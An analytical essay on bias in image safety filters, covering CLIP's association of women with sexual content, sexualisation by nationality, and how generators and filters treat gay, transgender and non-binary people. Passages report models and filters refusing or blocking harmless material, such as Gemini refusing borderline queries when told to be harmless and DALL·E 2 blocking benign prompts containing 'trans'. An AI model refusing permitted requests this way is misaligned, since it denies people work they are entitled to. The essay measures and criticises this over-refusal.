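The makers of each tool defined unsafe content differently, and the benchmark's annotators used yet another definition, so the ranking does not show that fixed concepts work better than trained classifiers. All the benchmark's images came from searches for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones are probably harder to classify than ordinary photographs. Coverage beyond sexual content was poor, with the best classifier reaching only 0.533 on hate.

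GPT-4V did best on sexual content but cost about $20 and took 50 minutes per thousand images. At that price, checking a dataset of 400 million images would have cost about $8 million. A classifier like LAION's needs only the embeddings, which dataset builders have often computed already. NVIDIA still supported such a classifier in 2026.

### Hard cases

A filter may delete a harmless picture because of a problem with its definition of unsafe content, its labels or its model. The definition is at fault if a classifier that applied it perfectly would still delete the picture. The labels are at fault if annotators did not follow the definition, and the model is at fault if the labels are correct but its predictions do not match them.

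Some definitions of unsafe content depend on gender. Sightengine's *Nudity Detection*, the documentation of a commercial service, classes a bare male chest as "partial nudity" but female nipples as "raw nudity", alongside pornography. NudeNet also has separate labels for exposed male and female breasts. A company that deletes only raw nudity will remove a photograph of a shirtless woman and keep one of a shirtless man, however accurate the classifier is. People can defend this rule by pointing to law or custom, or reject it as discriminatory, but retraining the model will not resolve that disagreement. The model must also distinguish gender to apply the rule, so removing all gender information from the embedding would make the rule impossible to apply.

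Breastfeeding raises a similar problem. A rule that counts only exposed genitalia allows a picture of breastfeeding, while one that counts all nudity blocks it if the breast is visible. NudeNet is right to report an exposed breast, and the error is treating every exposed breast as sexual. In a scheme like LAION's, the picture could go under "neutral", which covers everyday images of people, or "sexy", which includes nude photographs. The detector learns whichever label the people sorting the training images choose.

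The labels are the most likely reason a detector flags swimwear. If LAION's detector learned from a "sexy" group like Kim's, it reproduces those labels when it gives a high score to a woman playing beach volleyball. Stable Diffusion's checker has no such labels, so if it blocks a swimsuit for being too close to "nude", the cause is CLIP's similarities or the threshold.

No definition described here treats a kiss between two men differently from one between a man and a woman. A company may want to flag passionate kissing, and Hive's *Visual Moderation*, another commercial service, has a "suggestive" class for milder images, but such a rule would apply to both couples. If a classifier gives the two men a higher unsafe score in the same pose, clothing and setting, the definition doesn't explain the difference. An engineer would then check whether annotators marked same-sex kisses unsafe more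 often. Even if they did not, the training sample may be skewed. If most training images of two men touching are pornographic, the classifier can learn to treat such contact as a sign of pornography, even if every label is correct.

Researchers disagree about whether classifiers should flag nudity in classical art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) treats all artistic nudity as safe, so it counts flagging a painted nude as an error. *UnsafeBench* judges content regardless of artistic form, so it counts explicit paintings as unsafe. Changing a classifier's threshold does not resolve this disagreement. Of the three classifiers in the art study, the one that censored the fewest artworks was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at telling art from pornography.

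Whether a medical image is suitable can depend on where it is used. A photograph of a breast examination or an operation contains nudity or blood, both of which are on Safe-CLIP's list of unsafe concepts. The same photograph may be suitable for a textbook but not for an advertisement. Because its embedding is identical in both places, a filter also needs information about how the image will be used.

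### How well chatbots recognise unsafe concepts

In principle, chatbots that accept images can take such information into account. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested eight of them on 1,567 images of 75 concepts, such as self-cutting and sexual harassment. The models first had to pick the concept shown from four options. They then had to judge whether the image was acceptable in general settings such as social media, and whether an image showing a concept named in the question would be acceptable.

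| Model | Recognised the concept | Judged the image unsafe | Judged the named concept unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 97% | 70% | 92% |
| LLaVA-7B | 93% | 37% | 95% |

A model can therefore recognise a concept without judging it unsafe. The gap between images and text is harder to interpret, because the text question states the problem, whereas the model has to notice it in the image. All the images were labelled unsafe, so a model that judged every image unsafe would have scored 100 per cent. Some labels are also debatable, such as those for the flat Earth theory and the Illuminati, which were among the concepts that models most often judged safe.

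Qu, Backes and Zhang also gave three of the models an acceptable use for each concept, such as showing a Confederate flag in a documentary about extremism. LLaVA-7B classified only 26 per cent of the images and 7 per cent of the named concepts as acceptable, so it rejected more of the images than when it had no specific context. Perhaps words such as "extremist" in the question outweighed the educational purpose. The model may therefore also reject the medical photograph in a textbook.

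*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) also finds that recognition is not the main obstacle. Three models recognised the hazard in 48 to 51 of 60 image pairs but gave the right safety verdict for only 15 to 28. A pair counted as right only if the safety scores for both inputs fell on the correct side of a 0.5 cut-off. For a randomly chosen safe and unsafe input, the safe one got the higher score about 80 per cent of the time, so some of the failures come from where the cut-off lies.

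*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) added a "borderline" label for material that touches on a harmful topic without promoting harm, such as a question about a historical atrocity. Its benchmark pairs 8,187 real images with written queries. With borderline material counted as safe, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, had the highest F1 score, 74.6 per cent. Human annotators reached 91 per cent, but this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the correct answer. Models did worst when the image and text were harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a picture of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. Accuracy on such pairs was about 20 to 55 per cent.

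Palaskar and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave Google's Gemini 1.5. When told to be harmless, it refused 62.4 per cent of borderline queries and 90.8 per cent of unsafe ones. When told to be helpful, it refused 10.4 per cent of borderline queries and 53.9 per cent of unsafe ones. Telling the model to be helpful had much the same effect as loosening the cut-off in an embedding filter.

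## The association between women and sexual content

If CLIP places harmless photographs of women closer to sexual phrases than it does photographs of men, a filter based on these similarities will delete more of the photographs of women at the same cut-off. The main evidence for such an association comes from *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M. In psychology, sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a collection of body parts. Psychologists have found that people attribute fewer emotions, thoughts and intentions to women they see this way, and Wolfe and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in CLIP's embeddings.

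### Clothing and emotion

The photographs for the first two experiments came from SOBEM, a research collection that Ruzzante, Monachesi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database*. They hired ten white models through an agency and photographed each from the waist up, first in a black jumper and then in a black bra. The lighting, background and camera distance stayed the same. Each woman posed with a neutral expression and with weak and strong expressions of anger, sadness and happiness, once with her hair loose and once with it tied back, which gave 280 pictures in total.

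Wolfe and colleagues tested anger with an embedding association test on 20 pictures of angry women in jumpers and 20 pictures of the same women, also angry, in bras. They compared each picture with phrases such as "angry person" and "angry woman", and with the same phrases without "angry". Each picture's score measures how much adding "angry" improves its match with the text. A positive effect size means that adding "angry" improves the match more when the women are fully clothed.

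For strong anger, the effect size was positive in all nine models and significant in seven, with a maximum of 1.37. For sadness, the effect was significant in five models and reached 1.61. Most happiness results were not significant. The emotion result did not hold in ViT-L/14, which supplied the text encoder for early versions of Stable Diffusion. In that model, the effects for anger and sadness were small and not significant, and the happiness effect was large and in the opposite direction (−1.08).

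The women's anger and sadness were about as visible to people in the bra pictures as in the jumper pictures, or more so. Ruzzante and colleagues had 134 people rate the emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. Strong anger averaged 4.78 in the bra pictures and 4.73 in the jumper pictures, and strong sadness averaged 5.25 and 5.27. For weak sadness, people saw more of the emotion in the bra pictures (4.55 against 3.96), while five CLIP models associated those pictures less with sadness.

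People rated the partly clothed women as slightly less competent and less trustworthy than fully clothed women, as theories of objectification predict, but recognised their emotions about as well. CLIP associates the partly clothed women less with emotion, and people's ratings of these photographs show no clear equivalent.

A simpler explanation than objectification is that CLIP's embedding may capture less of a woman's expression when her underwear is visible, just as it might if she held a guitar or wore a clown costume. CLIP has to fit everything in a picture into one embedding, and a caption for a photograph of a woman in a bra is likely to mention the bra. Wolfe and colleagues made heat maps of the image regions that most affected the match with phrases such as "a photo of a happy person". The heat maps highlighted only the face in the jumper pictures, but the face and chest in the bra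 pictures. Both explanations predict this result. To tell them apart, researchers would need pictures of the same women with some other conspicuous object, and pictures of partly clothed men. SOBEM has neither, and Wolfe and colleagues knew of no equivalent collection for men.

The sample is also small and narrow, with only ten women, all white professional models. Each appears twice in every group of 20 pictures, so the pictures are not independent observations. But because the same women appear in both groups, differences in their faces, ages or builds cannot explain the effect, whereas few collections of web photographs allow those differences to be ruled out so cleanly.

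The second experiment tested whether the pattern carries over to a captioning program called Antarctic Captions. The program uses CLIP to find the words and phrases that best match a picture, has a language model turn them into sentences, and ranks the sentences with CLIP. The researchers generated 1,000 captions for each photograph. Words for the woman's emotion appeared less than half as often when she was partly clothed, and words for anger appeared less than once per 1,000 captions. Some carry-over was to be expected, because the program relies on CLIP's similarities at two stages and used ViT-B/32, one of the models with a strong effect for anger and sadness. The result might not hold for a chatbot such as LLaVA, which has additional trained layers.

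### Photographs of professionals

The third experiment compared women with men and is more relevant to content filters. Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 photographs from each of six Google image searches, which combined "female" or "male" with "scientist", "doctor" or "CEO". They left out pictures that were sexually suggestive, showed a famous person or showed more than one person. One set of attributes contained phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to have sex with". The other contained job titles, such as "scientist" and "researcher" for the science test.

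The table gives the effect sizes for all nine models, using the strong expressions for the emotion tests. "ViT" means a vision transformer and "RN" an older convolutional network. An asterisk marks a significant result (p < 0.05). In the last three columns, a positive number means that women's photographs were closer than men's to the sexual phrases, relative to the job titles.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
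|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
| RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
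| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

The association was significant in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. ViT-L/14 had the largest effect for medicine but showed no effect for anger or sadness, so the emotion and profession tests seem to measure different things.

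Each of these scores is a photograph's similarity to the sexual phrases minus its similarity to the job titles, so a higher score for women does not necessarily mean that CLIP places them closer to the sexual phrases. Suppose photographs of a woman and a man who both run companies each have a cosine of 0.18 with the sexual phrases, but the woman's has a cosine of 0.22 with the job titles and the man's has 0.25. Her score is −0.04 and his is −0.07, so the test counts her as more associated with sex, even though the whole gap comes from CLIP matching job titles such as "chief executive officer" better with men. This is a serious possibility, because Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP tends to place a word nearer to the gender that appears more often in the pictures captioned with it. The published effect sizes combine the two similarities, so they cannot rule it out.

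How much this matters depends on the system. A classifier that chooses between "scientist" and a sexual label compares these two similarities, so a woman's photograph is more likely to get the wrong label whichever of them is the cause. A filter that applies a cut-off to the similarity with "a pornographic photo" uses only one of them, so the third experiment is at best suggestive evidence about that filter.

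The photographs are another weakness. A search engine chose them, and pictures of female and male CEOs may differ in pose, make-up, clothing or background even after the researchers removed the suggestive ones. The science test, which used photographs of both women and men in laboratories, gave the weakest results. The shared setting may have removed a difference that inflated the results of the other two tests, or the laboratory equipment may have caused all the photographs to be associated with science.

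The nine models do not provide nine independent confirmations, because all of them were tested on the same photographs and eight were trained on the same OpenAI data. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend much on the network's architecture. The OpenCLIP model is better evidence that the association is widespread, because it was trained on different data and still gave significant results in all three professions.

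In the fourth experiment, an automatic detector classified images from two generators that use CLIP as sexual far more often when the prompts were about girls than when they were about boys.

### Images optimised to match a phrase

A generator has many parts besides CLIP, so its images do not show which part is responsible. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, found a way to make pictures with CLIP alone. Their method, model inversion, starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the image's embedding moves closer to that of a chosen phrase $T$:

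$$\max_{x}\;\cos\big(f(A(x)),\,g(T)\big)-R(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, and $f$ and $g$ are CLIP's image and text encoders. At each step, $A$ randomly shifts, rotates or recolours the image, because a real picture of a dog still looks like a dog after such changes. The penalty $R$ discourages noisy pixels. After 3,400 steps, the image is often a recognisable picture of what the phrase describes.

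Some ordinary phrases led to images that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as unsafe. To compare women and men, Kazemi and colleagues used the names of five female and four male celebrities and made 100 images per name with each of three models. The models had the same architecture (ViT-B/16) but different training data. Averaging the published counts gives the following numbers of flagged images per 100:

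| | OpenAI's data | LAION-2B | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five women's names | 66.2 | 17.2 | 36.8 |
| Four men's names | 14.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

The gap is large for OpenAI's model and much smaller for the one trained on LAION-2B. This fits the finding by Ghate and colleagues that training data explains differences in association better than architecture does. But the counts varied widely between names. With OpenAI's model, the counts for women ranged from 9 to 94. With the LAION-2B model, one man's name produced more flagged images than four of the five women's names. An actor's best-known roles can also affect the captions that accompany their name, and nine names are too few to average this out.

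The checker is a further problem because it also uses CLIP. If CLIP associates women with sexual content, the checker may flag harmless pictures of women, which would exaggerate the gap. In one test that avoids both the checker and the optimised images, Kazemi and colleagues used only the text encoder to compare celebrities' names with a list of 11,913 words. The words closest to one actress's name included many sexual terms, while those closest to two actors' names included swear words but few sexual terms. This is direct evidence of an association in the text embeddings, but only for a handful of people.

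The most surprising result, and a harder one to interpret, is that the phrase "A beautiful landscape" led to flagged images in three separate attempts, as did phrases about a map of Africa and a scientist at work. The words closest to the landscape phrase were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "peaceful", but those closest to the finished image were a mix of insults, ethnic slurs and sexual terms, many of which could hardly describe any picture. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the training data probably contained a lot of unsafe material.

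This result is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may well be true. Optimisation can produce images unlike any photograph in the training data, and the embeddings of such images may be unreliable. Rude words could also easily come up by chance, since roughly a sixth of the list came from collections of profanity and names of body parts. The embedding of an ordinary landscape photograph need not be close to those of sexual content. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that what appears when CLIP generates images may not appear in its normal uses.

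### Differences between nationalities

Wolfe and colleagues' SOBEM photographs showed only white women, but the researchers expected the association to be stronger for women of other ethnicities. A later study, *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023), found large differences by nationality in Stable Diffusion. Ghosh and Caliskan set out to learn whom version 2.1 draws when asked for "a person". They used prompts such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru" and made 50 images for each. They had not been looking for sexual content, according to the University of Washington (2023), where both work, but they examined it after the generator's safety checker replaced 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru with black squares.

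They scored the images with a separate detector, a small convolutional network that gives each image a probability for five categories. Two of these are "sexy" and "neutral". The average "sexy" score was 0.04 for men and 0.26 for women, and it varied widely by country:

| Prompt: a woman from | "Sexy" | "Neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
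| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| the USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| the UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The title's "Women of Color" is broader than these scores support. The four highest scores are all for Latin American countries. India scores only slightly above the United States, Egypt scores below it, and Ethiopia and Japan score below the United Kingdom. Ghosh and Caliskan concluded that the generator sexualised Indian and Egyptian women too, but they based this more on their own inspection of the images than on the detector's scores.

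The exact scores also need caution. Probabilities for five mutually exclusive categories should add up to one, so the averages for two of them cannot total more than one. They total 1.24 for Colombia and more than one for most other countries, and the paper contains no explanation. A small error would not matter for the large contrast between Venezuela and Japan, but it could matter for the difference between India and the United States.

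Aylin Caliskan, who worked on both this study and Wolfe and colleagues', told the university that models have less data about underrepresented groups and that this data tends to be stereotypical. This could explain why adding "from Venezuela" to a prompt changes the pictures so much. The study tested only the generator's output, so it does not show whether the cause lies in the captions, the text encoder or a later stage of training.

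### Can the detector be trusted?

Ghosh and Caliskan's detector uses the same five categories as Alexander Kim's dataset, so a high "sexy" score may only mean that the image shows swimwear. The detector might also flag women more readily than men who are equally undressed. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that the detector tends to miss sexual images, so their results, if anything, understate the problem.

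Their reply relies on a check by Wolfe and colleagues, who had used the same detector. Two of the researchers labelled 200 generated images of young adults before seeing the detector's results:

| Share of images judged sexual | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The detector flagged fewer images as sexual than either researcher did, and the shortfall was proportionally larger for men. It flagged between a half and two-thirds as many images of women as the researchers did, but only a quarter to a third as many images of men. Images of women were sexual about 16 times as often as images of men by the detector's count, compared with seven or eight times by the researchers' counts. A detector can therefore miss sexual images overall and still exaggerate the ratio between women and men. The detector cannot have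 created the difference here, because both researchers also found a large one.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Wolfe and colleagues' tests on SigLIP 2 or another recent encoder. Ghate and colleagues' large comparison covered only associations with pleasantness. Google's filtering of SigLIP 2's training data may have weakened the association with sexual content, but no one has published a test of whether it did.

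The recent evidence comes from image generators. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) made 26,400 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman". In both versions, an automatic detector flagged images of women as unsafe more often than images of men. The researchers also saw more bare skin at the neck, shoulders and chest in the images of women, whatever the prompt said about the person's character. The experiment cannot show how much of this comes from the text encoder and how much from the rest of the generator.

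In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score the quality of generated images and help developers improve generators. One of them, PickScore, is CLIP trained further on people's choices between pairs of images. The researchers took prompts about everyday scenes, such as a woman holding a phone, and repeatedly adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the score, much as Kazemi and colleagues had adjusted pixels.

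Optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that a detector flagged as unsafe. Averaged over three generators, the increase was 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The researchers also measured the proportion of each visible person that was bare skin, which does not depend on how a detector defines sexual content. This proportion rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. However, PickScore's higher scores for such images may come from the choices people made between pairs of images in its training data, rather than from CLIP's original training.

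In contrast, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) used ratings from people rather than a detector, and some of the images they rated came from F-Lite, a generator trained only on images marked safe for work. Images of women from neutral prompts received lower ratings for sexual content than images of men from either positively or negatively worded prompts. Negative wording raised the ratings for both genders. Because the prompts differed in wording as well as gender, the comparison does not show that women are rated lower than men under the same prompt, but it does suggest that a generator need not sexualise women by default.

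## Sexual orientation and gender identity

Most tests use perceived gender, but a photograph usually doesn't show a person's gender identity or sexual orientation. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. A transgender person, whose gender differs from the one on their original birth certificate, may look no different from a cisgender person, whose gender matches it. Similarly, a photograph of a lesbian at her desk doesn't show her sexual orientation.

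CLIP can learn from captions to link words such as "gay" and "transgender" to the words around them, rainbow flags, pictures of same-sex couples, or a stereotype of what a gay man's face looks like. But pictures captioned with these words are an unrepresentative sample of pictures of gay and transgender people. A woman who posts a holiday picture of herself and her wife may write only "us in Lisbon", so a model can't learn anything about the word "lesbian" from that picture. The word is more likely to appear where orientation is the topic, such as on a poster for a Pride march or on a pornographic website.

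The gender CLIP infers from a photograph may not match how the person describes themselves. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who consented to the use of their images and stated their own pronouns. CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyle did not fit gender stereotypes, such as those with long hair who use "he".

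Research on sexual orientation and gender identity has examined training captions, embeddings and generated images, and a finding about one may not hold for the others. For example, captions may associate a word with pornography even if the image encoder does not place harmless photographs of gay couples near pornography. An image generator may also sexualise transgender people because of a training stage that does not involve CLIP.

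### What accompanies the words in captions

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) proposed a procedure for checking how a large dataset depicts people. They tried it on LAION-400M in what they called a "toy example". They searched the captions for identity terms, and used one classifier to assign topics to the text and another to find sexual content in the images.

The words most strongly associated with each queer identity term were mostly other queer identity terms, as one would expect if many captions are lists of tags. Sexual topics were prominent for a range of sexual identities and for "transsexual", an older term for transgender people that many consider derogatory. They were also prominent for "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn".

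The result for "heterosexuality" suggests that part of the problem is the vocabulary. Few people describe the wedding of a man and a woman as heterosexual, so the word appears mainly where the subject is sex or sexuality. The same may be true of some words for queer identities. The analysis therefore shows that sexual content accompanies certain identity *terms* in LAION-400M, but it does not measure how often pictures of LGBTQ people are sexual, because many captions of such pictures never mention identity.

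Díaz and colleagues warn that filtering out sexual content could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. They suggest adding other examples to make up for the loss, or tagging sexual text instead of deleting it. The estimate depends on classifiers whose error rates they do not report, and a classifier that labelled "lesbian" as a sexual word would inflate it. Some of these terms are already rare in filtered data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined captions for about 625,000 images that a CLIP-based filter had rated most beautiful. They found 15,706 captions that mentioned women, 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

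Girrbach and colleagues showed that caption statistics predict associations for women and men in the embedding. The same probably holds for queer identity terms, but testing this would require comparing the captions with a model's embeddings, and SoUnD covers only the data.

### Photographs and words in the embedding

The most direct evidence about embeddings comes from *Multi-Modal Bias* (Janghorbani and de Melo, 2023), which applied the embedding association test to sexual orientation and other characteristics. The study tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32, using 60 positive and 60 negative words as attributes. For each group, Janghorbani and de Melo searched Flickr with 10 to 12 keywords, had annotators discard irrelevant or explicit pictures, and kept 250 photographs.

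The LGBTQ photographs were much closer to the negative words, relative to the positive ones, than the heterosexual photographs were, with an effect size of 1.67. The effect size was 1.46 when pleasant and unpleasant pictures replaced the words, and 0.93 when the test used only text. To reduce bias, the researchers removed 54 selected coordinates, about a tenth of the embedding, but this lowered the effect size of 1.67 only to 0.92. Like information about gender, the association is spread over many coordinates.

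The 15 words that CLIP matched best with the heterosexual photographs were all positive, such as "love" and "cherished". Most of the words for the LGBTQ photographs were negative, including "vulgar", "perverse" and "indecent", even though the annotators had removed explicit images. However, the differences between words were small. For the LGBTQ photographs, "admirable" scored 21.4 on the study's scale and "vulgar" scored 21.0.

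The list also included "oppression", "prejudice" and "hateful", which suit a photograph of a protest against discrimination. This suggests another explanation. If the keywords returned mostly photographs of marches for one group and of couples for the other, the test compared political images with romantic ones as well as gay people with straight people. The text-only result avoids this problem, but it relies on only about 20 phrases per group.

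The test also measured pleasantness, not sexual content. Words such as "indecent" suggest a link between the two, but assessing a filter requires testing more specifically whether harmless pictures of same-sex couples lie closer to "a pornographic photo" than similar pictures of other couples do. The LGBTQ group in this study covers only sexual orientation, so the result provides no evidence about transgender or non-binary people.

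### Stereotypes about faces

Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested whether CLIP shares people's first impressions of faces, including the impression that someone looks gay. (Robert Wolfe also led the 2022 study of sexual objectification.) They used 1,004 computer-generated faces that at least 30 people each had rated on 34 attributes. For every face $I$, they computed

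$$s(I)=\cos(I,\text{“…someone who is gay”})-\cos(I,\text{“…someone who is straight”})$$

where each phrase begins "a photo of". They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that CLIP ordered the faces exactly as people did.

The study covered 43 models. To isolate the effect of training data, the researchers compared 27 of them, nine for each of three dataset sizes. The average correlations for three of the attributes were:

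| Training pairs | Gay | Trustworthy | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| 400 million | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| 2 billion | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The stereotype about sexuality grew gradually with the amount of training data. The correlation for "gay" was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset and rose significantly with both increases in dataset size. According to the paper's abstract, human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality "emerge only in models trained on the largest dataset", which describes the results for trustworthiness well but not those for sexuality.

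Neither the number of parameters nor the length of training had a detectable effect on how closely the models matched human raters. CLIP did best on attributes the raters agreed about. This fits the idea that it learns the impressions caption writers share, and that a larger dataset gives it more chances to learn the subtle ones.

A higher correlation means only that CLIP is closer to the raters' stereotype. None of these numbers measures the ability to detect anyone's orientation, because the faces are not of real people. Wolfe and colleagues warn against treating the study as support for predicting such attributes from photographs. Part of the score may reflect perceived gender, since sexuality clustered with gender, age and smugness in both the human ratings and CLIP's scores.

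The same study shows that findings about embeddings may not extend to generated images. The researchers used three versions of Stable Diffusion, all with CLIP text encoders, to generate portraits of gay and straight people, then tested whether a classifier fitted to the human ratings could tell the two sets apart. Its F1 scores were between 0.37 and 0.56, while labeling every portrait gay would have scored 0.67. Either the generators did not reproduce the stereotype or the classifier, which used a different image encoder, could not detect it.

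### Transgender and non-binary people in generated images

Image generators treat some gender identities differently. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) put identity terms into ten sentence templates and gave the resulting 231 prompts, such as "Transgender man at a corporate event", to DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Six annotators examined 984 of the images and noted, among other things, whether they showed or implied a naked torso or crotch.

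Nudity appeared in 12 per cent of the images for "trans" terms and 14 per cent of those for "two-spirit", a term that some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender. Both rates were significantly higher than for prompts such as "a woman", which do not specify whether the person is transgender. However, the p-values of 0.016 and 0.009 overstate the strength of the evidence, because the tests treated images as independent although several came from the same prompt, and the researchers compared many groups.

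Prompts with the word "cisgender" also produced nudity in 8 per cent of images, and Ungless and colleagues suggest that the "gender" in the word may be the trigger. This resembles the result for "heterosexuality" in LAION's captions. A word for the majority can also acquire sexual associations when people seldom use it to describe ordinary pictures.

The generators also often used symbols. Annotators saw text or symbols in 28 per cent of the images for non-binary terms and flags in 18 per cent of those for "queer". For "two-spirit", the generators often drew two people wearing rough imitations of traditional Indigenous clothing. They often drew transgender women with features such as facial hair. Some transgender women have such features, but repeating them across images turns them into a stereotype.

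Safety filters that react to identity terms also make the people those terms describe harder to depict at all. Stable Diffusion's checker replaced the results of some harmless-sounding prompts with black squares, most often when the prompt contained "transgender", yet it let through graphic images of genitals. DALL·E 2 blocked several prompts about a smiling person "stroking" their dog when the prompts included "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender", but accepted the same sentence about a man or a woman.

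These results cover three systems from 2022 and cannot show whether the text encoder, the rest of the generator or its filters caused the difference. Later systems may err in the other direction. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, held a workshop where 13 queer artists used GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 and struggled with what the researchers call the models' "hyper-positivity and anti-sexuality". A generator may avoid sexualising queer people by refusing to make queer art about sex.

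### What the people depicted want

Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 35 people who are not cisgender and interviewed four of them. Nearly all respondents expected image generators to cause harm, and on average they rated that harm as moderate. They worried most about misrepresentation and its effect on how others think and behave.

The survey offered seven ways of handling identity terms. Respondents strongly disliked having the generator ignore the terms, with or without a notice or a symbolic flag. They were split on a warning that the output might be offensive: the average rating was low, but one group found the warning fairly satisfactory. Interviewees objected that such labels could make the community seem offensive. Respondents clearly favoured training on more pictures of people who are not cisgender, although some doubted that such a collection could be representative or safe.

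This evidence covers the preferences of one part of the community. All the respondents knew something about AI, 30 of the 35 were white, and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. None of the interviewees was a transgender woman, although the black squares and the nudity affect transgender women directly. Still, the answers are evidence against the common engineering fix of deleting the identity term, which avoids an offensive picture of a transgender person by producing a picture of someone else.

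### Too few pictures to test

Researchers who want to repeat such tests on a newer encoder have few suitable photographs. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a dataset Meta built to test vision models for unequal treatment, contains images of about 50,000 people. Annotators labeled "perceived gender presentation" because nobody can determine gender from an image alone. They placed 95 people outside the two main categories, an average of fewer than two for each of the dataset's 52 occupations and activities.

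If a filter wrongly deleted 5 of those 95 photographs, the estimated error rate would be about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 per cent. If the true rate for women were 3 per cent, this result would not show whether the rate for non-binary people was the same or several times higher.

Many studies exclude even these pictures. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) leaves out FACET pictures of people labelled non-binary or unsure to stay comparable with earlier work, which gives later studies the same reason to exclude them. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for decisions in hiring, law and healthcare, has 855 male and 650 female faces and acknowledges the two-category scheme as a limitation. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) also breaks down its captioning results only by male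 and female.

FHIBE has six pronoun categories, but its published CLIP results compare only "he" and "she". The dataset omits gender identity because it can be sensitive, especially for minorities. It does record interactions such as hugging, and 623 of its images show a participant with another consenting person. Researchers could therefore look for images of two men embracing, but they could not tell whether the men were a couple or brothers.

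Tests for language models are more developed. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) found that language models reproduce negative stereotypes of these groups, although most bias research on language still treats gender as binary. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of test sentences based on 430 experiences of bias reported by 103 queer people. More than a quarter of the pairs concern non-binary identities.

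In *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch test of the same type, a score of 50 per cent means that a model prefers stereotyped sentences no more often than their counterparts. One overall average was close to 50, but the score was about 74 for transgender identities and about 36 for gay identities. A single "LGBTQ" score for an image encoder, like the one in Janghorbani and de Melo's study, could hide an equally large difference.

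No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how close SigLIP 2, or any other recent encoder, places same-sex couples or transgender people to sexual content. Larger labelled image collections would help, but someone could use the labels to train a system that picks out people who are not cisgender. Because of this risk, Ungless and colleagues shared their own images only on request.

A test of same-sex couples could avoid that risk because it does not require knowing anyone's real orientation. Actors could pose as couples in every combination of men and women, with the same clothes, gestures and background, much as the women in SOBEM posed in both a jumper and a bra. If the pairs of men scored closer to "a pornographic photo" than the mixed pairs did, the setting and the amount of bare skin could not explain the difference.

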